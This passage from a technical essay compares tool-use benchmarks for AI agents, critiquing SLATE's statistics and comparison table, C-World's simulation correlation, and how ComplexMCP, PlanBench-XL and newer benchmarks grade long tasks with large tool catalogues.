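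The scores are also imprecise. The same ReAct figures appear in another experiment on 50 tasks, so the main results probably come from 50 tasks too. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so EGB's nine-point lead over Reflexion with Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be smaller on other tasks.

### The same success rate with half the matches

With ReAct, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, matched fewer than half as many tools as Claude Sonnet 4, but the two models completed the same share of tasks. If each of five calls had to match and mistakes were independent, Claude would complete 13% of tasks and Qwen 0.2%.

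The other results suggest that this isn't a copying error. The two models also had similar success rates with Reflexion and with the sampling version of EGB. Qwen's results with model probabilities also allow a rough check of its success rate without retries. EGB rescued 68 of 114 failed first attempts and reached a final success rate of 67.8%. These figures imply about 143 tasks over all runs, of which Qwen completed about 29, or 20%, at the first attempt.

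The appendix contains the nearest thing to an explanation. When Wei and colleagues examined the 68 rescued runs, they found three kinds of repair:

- In 17.6%, the agent switched to the recorded tool.
- In 30.9%, a different choice at one step led to correct choices later.
- In 51.5%, the agent used a tool with a different name that returned an equivalent result.

If SLATE has many equivalent tools, tool match understates what an agent gets right, and Qwen may have used these equivalents more than Claude did. Many equivalents are plausible in a catalogue that one model invented, even after Claude merged the obvious duplicates. But the breakdown covers EGB's repairs, not ReAct runs, and it doesn't explain why Claude gained nothing from matching so many more tools. Claude may have filled in more arguments wrongly, or the final check may accept results it shouldn't. In the water-bottle task,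 for example, the last call returns only `success="true"`, which other tools could also return.

Whatever the reason, tool match doesn't show which of these two models completes more tasks. SLATE's origin also seems unlikely to have given Claude Sonnet 4 much of an advantage in completed tasks. Wei and colleagues warn that Claude 3.7's habits may still bias the benchmark, so they emphasize comparisons between methods that use the same model.

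Familiarity with the tools matters more than either the model or the method. When ReAct agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 could consult records of runs on 50 other SLATE tasks, their success rate rose from 29.3% to 86.3%, and tool match from 66.4% to 92.7%. Those tasks came from the same generator and used the same 253 tools, so much of SLATE's difficulty must lie in learning which of several plausible names the generator tends to use. The gain is realistic, since a business could also give its agent records of past work, but it means that a low score on SLATE is weak evidence that an agent can't handle long tasks.

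### Testing the checklist

To support their claim, Wei and colleagues classified 12 other benchmarks by the same four properties. Several entries don't fit the way those benchmarks work:

| Benchmark | Entry in the SLATE comparison | What the benchmark does |
|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | 1,000 or more tools | tests agents on 73; the other 2,138 occur only in training data |
| ToolBench | deterministic results | calls live services, many of which later stopped working |
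| Gorilla's APIBench | deterministic results | compares the text of calls and never runs them |
| τ-bench and τ²-Bench | only the second has deterministic results | both run their databases as code and have a language model play the customer |
| τ²-Bench | ten or more steps | picture-message tasks, for example, average six actions and take at most twelve |
| TRAJECT-Bench | ten or more steps | has queries that need from three to more than ten tools |
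| Toolathlon | deterministic results | sends some of its calls to remote services such as GitHub |

The API-Bank entry is the clearest mistake. TRAJECT-Bench (He et al.) contradicts it in its own comparison, where API-Bank doesn't count as having a large and diverse set of tools. The entry for TRAJECT-Bench is also generous, because many of its queries consist of parallel calls. These calls don't depend on one another, so even ten of them don't make a long task in the sense of ten dependent steps.

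Two other comparisons seem to contradict Wei and colleagues, mostly because they use different definitions. In their comparison for ComplexMCP, Li and colleagues mark τ-bench and ToolSandbox as deterministic and ToolBench as not. SLATE's entries are the reverse, but its column describes what a tool returns, while Li and colleagues' column describes grading. Li and colleagues also count MCP-Bench, with 250 tools, as large-scale.

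In their comparison for PlanBench-XL, Liu and colleagues count a task as long if it takes about 25 turns. They agree with Wei and colleagues about task length for all five benchmarks that appear in both comparisons. Their threshold is hard to follow elsewhere, because they give LiveMCPBench at least partial credit for long tasks and MCP-Universe none, even though MCP-Universe tasks take more turns on average (7.5, compared with 5.6 for LiveMCPBench).

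Even after these corrections, no earlier benchmark in the table has all four properties. Most of the corrections remove a property. The main exception is τ-bench, which should arguably be listed as having deterministic tools, but it has only 28 tools. The claim about earlier work therefore still holds, but the table isn't reliable enough for choosing a benchmark.

This result depends heavily on the cut-off of 1,000 tools. Toolathlon has the other three properties in Wei and colleagues' own table, so with a cut-off of 500 it would have met all four criteria six months before SLATE appeared.

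### C-World

SLATE's comparison omits C-World, which first appeared in January 2026 under the name ToolGym. Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected its 5,571 working tools from 276 MCP servers, covering applications such as Gmail and GitHub. They called every tool with valid arguments and kept those that returned a usable result.

To create a task, a program picks one to three tools at random, finds related ones, and selects a mix from different servers. A language model then writes a request that needs most of them and adds constraints, such as checking a fact in several sources. The request doesn't name the tools, and the agent starts with only a search tool. The benchmark has 50 tasks, on which the nine main models averaged between 11 and 52 tool calls.

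C-World also deliberately disrupts tasks. A program between the agent and the tools can return a timeout, cut off a long result, or change the user's request partway through. In one task, an agent had just answered a question about company earnings when the user also asked for a spreadsheet, two calendar events and a project board. Every model faces the same number of each kind of disruption, though at different points in the task.

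C-World does not check the records. Programs inspect the log for valid arguments, call order and the number of sources used. Three language models judge whether the agent completed the task, mainly from its trajectory and final answer. They gave the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, 4.75 out of 10 for completeness. The "success rate" in the same results appears to measure only how often tool calls worked. GPT-4o mini had a success rate of 87.5% but a completeness score of 1.13.

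Live services make these results hard to repeat, so Xi and colleagues also built a version in which a language model invents the tools' replies. They report a rank correlation of 0.883 between the nine models' results in the two versions, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and conclude that simulation can replace live services. But the overall scores they publish don't support that figure. With $d_i$ as the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation for nine models is

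$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{9(9^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 48}{720} = 0.60$$

Comparing with the live scores after the first turn, rather than the final scores, does give 0.883. (A turn in C-World is the work a model does before a planning program reviews progress, often more than 20 steps.) GPT-5.2, for example, ranked third in the simulation, first after one turn on live services and seventh on the full live tasks. The simulation may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well models start a task, but it's a much weaker guide to how well they finish.

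### Twelve benchmarks side by side

The next table covers a dozen benchmarks, from the smallest catalogue to the largest. Task lengths are in different units because some papers report turns and others report calls or tools.

| Benchmark | Catalogue | Exposed tools | Typical length | Source of tool results | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 28 | 13 or 15 | at most 30 actions | coded sandbox | final records and required text |
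| API-Bank | 73 in the test | a few, or found by search | 2.4 calls | code and saved responses | effects of each call |
| MCP-Atlas | 220 | 6 to 37 | 9.8 reference steps | live services | LLM judge with a list of facts |
| ComplexMCP | 315 | all 315 | about 10 calls for the better models | coded sandbox | final records |
| LiveMCPBench | 527 | found by search | 5.6 turns | live services | LLM judge with key points |
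| Toolathlon | 604 | 28 to 128 | 26.8 turns | local software and live services | a script for each task |
| SLATE | 1,000 | candidates for each step | mostly 4 to 7 calls planned | stored responses | final result |
| TRAJECT-Bench | 1,228 | one domain's tools, or 20 | 3 to more than 10 tools | live services | recorded calls and LLM judge |
| PlanBench-XL | 1,665 | up to 30 per search | 25 turns, including searches | coded database | final answer and how the agent found it |
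| BFCL V4 | over 2,000 | usually a few | 3.8 turns in multi-turn tasks | code and live web search | recorded calls, records and answers |
| C-World | 5,571 | found by search | 11 to 52 calls | live services | log checks and LLM judges |
| ToolBench | 16,464 | usually 15 or fewer | 4 steps | live services | LLM judge |

ComplexMCP is the only benchmark in the table with more than 200 tools that normally shows the agent all of them. It also shows the most tools at once, although eight others have larger catalogues. Catalogue size therefore has little to do with whether a benchmark tests how well an agent handles a long list of tool descriptions.

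No benchmark in the table has more than 1,000 tools and grades long tasks by comparing the final records. BFCL checks records after each turn, but its multi-turn tasks are short and expose only a few of its functions at a time.

### Which come closest?

PlanBench-XL, released after SLATE, is the benchmark that most plausibly meets all four conditions. Unlike SLATE, it makes the agent find the tools and work out the plan. But most of its tools are unreliable imitations, and its shortest solutions take fewer than ten calls, so it reaches ten steps only if searches count as steps.

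Its more important limitation is that the agent only has to find information. All the tools have names of the form "get this from that", and each returns a single kind of value. Even tools that represent an action, such as creating a record, just look up a stored value. Liu and colleagues check that the agent obtained its answer through a valid sequence of calls, which prevents guessing, but they don't test whether it can change ten records without altering the others.

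ComplexMCP tests that combination. It has the strictest check in the table, and its tools depend on each other in ways that aren't stated in the request. But it is small, with 315 tools and only 47 tasks. For a business whose agent will change customers' data, it's probably a better guide than SLATE or PlanBench-XL, even though their catalogues are larger.

Toolathlon uses real software, which makes its tasks somewhat less repeatable, and the agent has to do little searching for tools. C-World has the most realistic search problem, since an agent has to find the tools it needs among thousands of real ones. But nobody can rerun its tasks under identical conditions, and a judge could pass an agent that created the calendar events on the wrong dates.

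Despite its four ticks, SLATE tests only whether an agent can carry out a written plan by choosing from many similar tools and passing results from one call to the next. That's useful, and few of the older selection suites test it. A developer who wants to know whether an agent can take a vague request and finish the job needs another benchmark.

### Newer benchmarks and the cost of scale

Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 combine longer tasks with checks of the final state. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), itself a benchmark of connected professional assignments, ClawMark simulates work that lasts several days. Its services change between turns, so an agent can't assume that yesterday's calendar is still correct, and a program checks the services' final state. WildClaw-Bench runs agents with real tools inside command-line programs that people already use, and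 grades them with fixed rules, checks of the environment and a language-model judge. These designs mainly make the work longer or more realistic rather than enlarging the catalogue. But so many benchmarks are appearing that one with thousands of tools and checks on the final records of long tasks may already exist.

The main obstacle to building such a benchmark is the amount of code it requires. At the pace of API-Bank's engineers, one person would need more than five years to write 1,000 working tools, and API-Bank's tools are simpler than ComplexMCP's. The builders would then need to write tasks that use enough of those tools for the size of the catalogue to matter, and specify the correct final state for each task.

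*E-Bench* (2026) shows how language models could do much of this work. It has 323 tasks in three simulated corporate products, and every task changes the records. To create a task, an agent explores the product, makes the intended change itself, and saves the difference between the database before and after as the answer key. Another agent can then pass by reaching the same result in a different way. The method avoids SLATE's problem of invented replies, because the changes happen in a working environment, but it doesn't guarantee that the request matches the saved change. If the agent that wrote the lamp task had cancelled the kettle by mistake, the answer key would contain the same mistake, so someone would still have to check it.

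A larger benchmark would probably also include requests whose success can't be judged from records alone, such as a request to explain a fee clearly. For such cases, Vaghasiya and colleagues propose Tool-Veritas, a grading system in which a program checks the state of the sandbox after each turn and a language model judges only what the program can't. The language model can't overturn a failed check, so an agent that explained the fee clearly but charged the wrong card would still fail.
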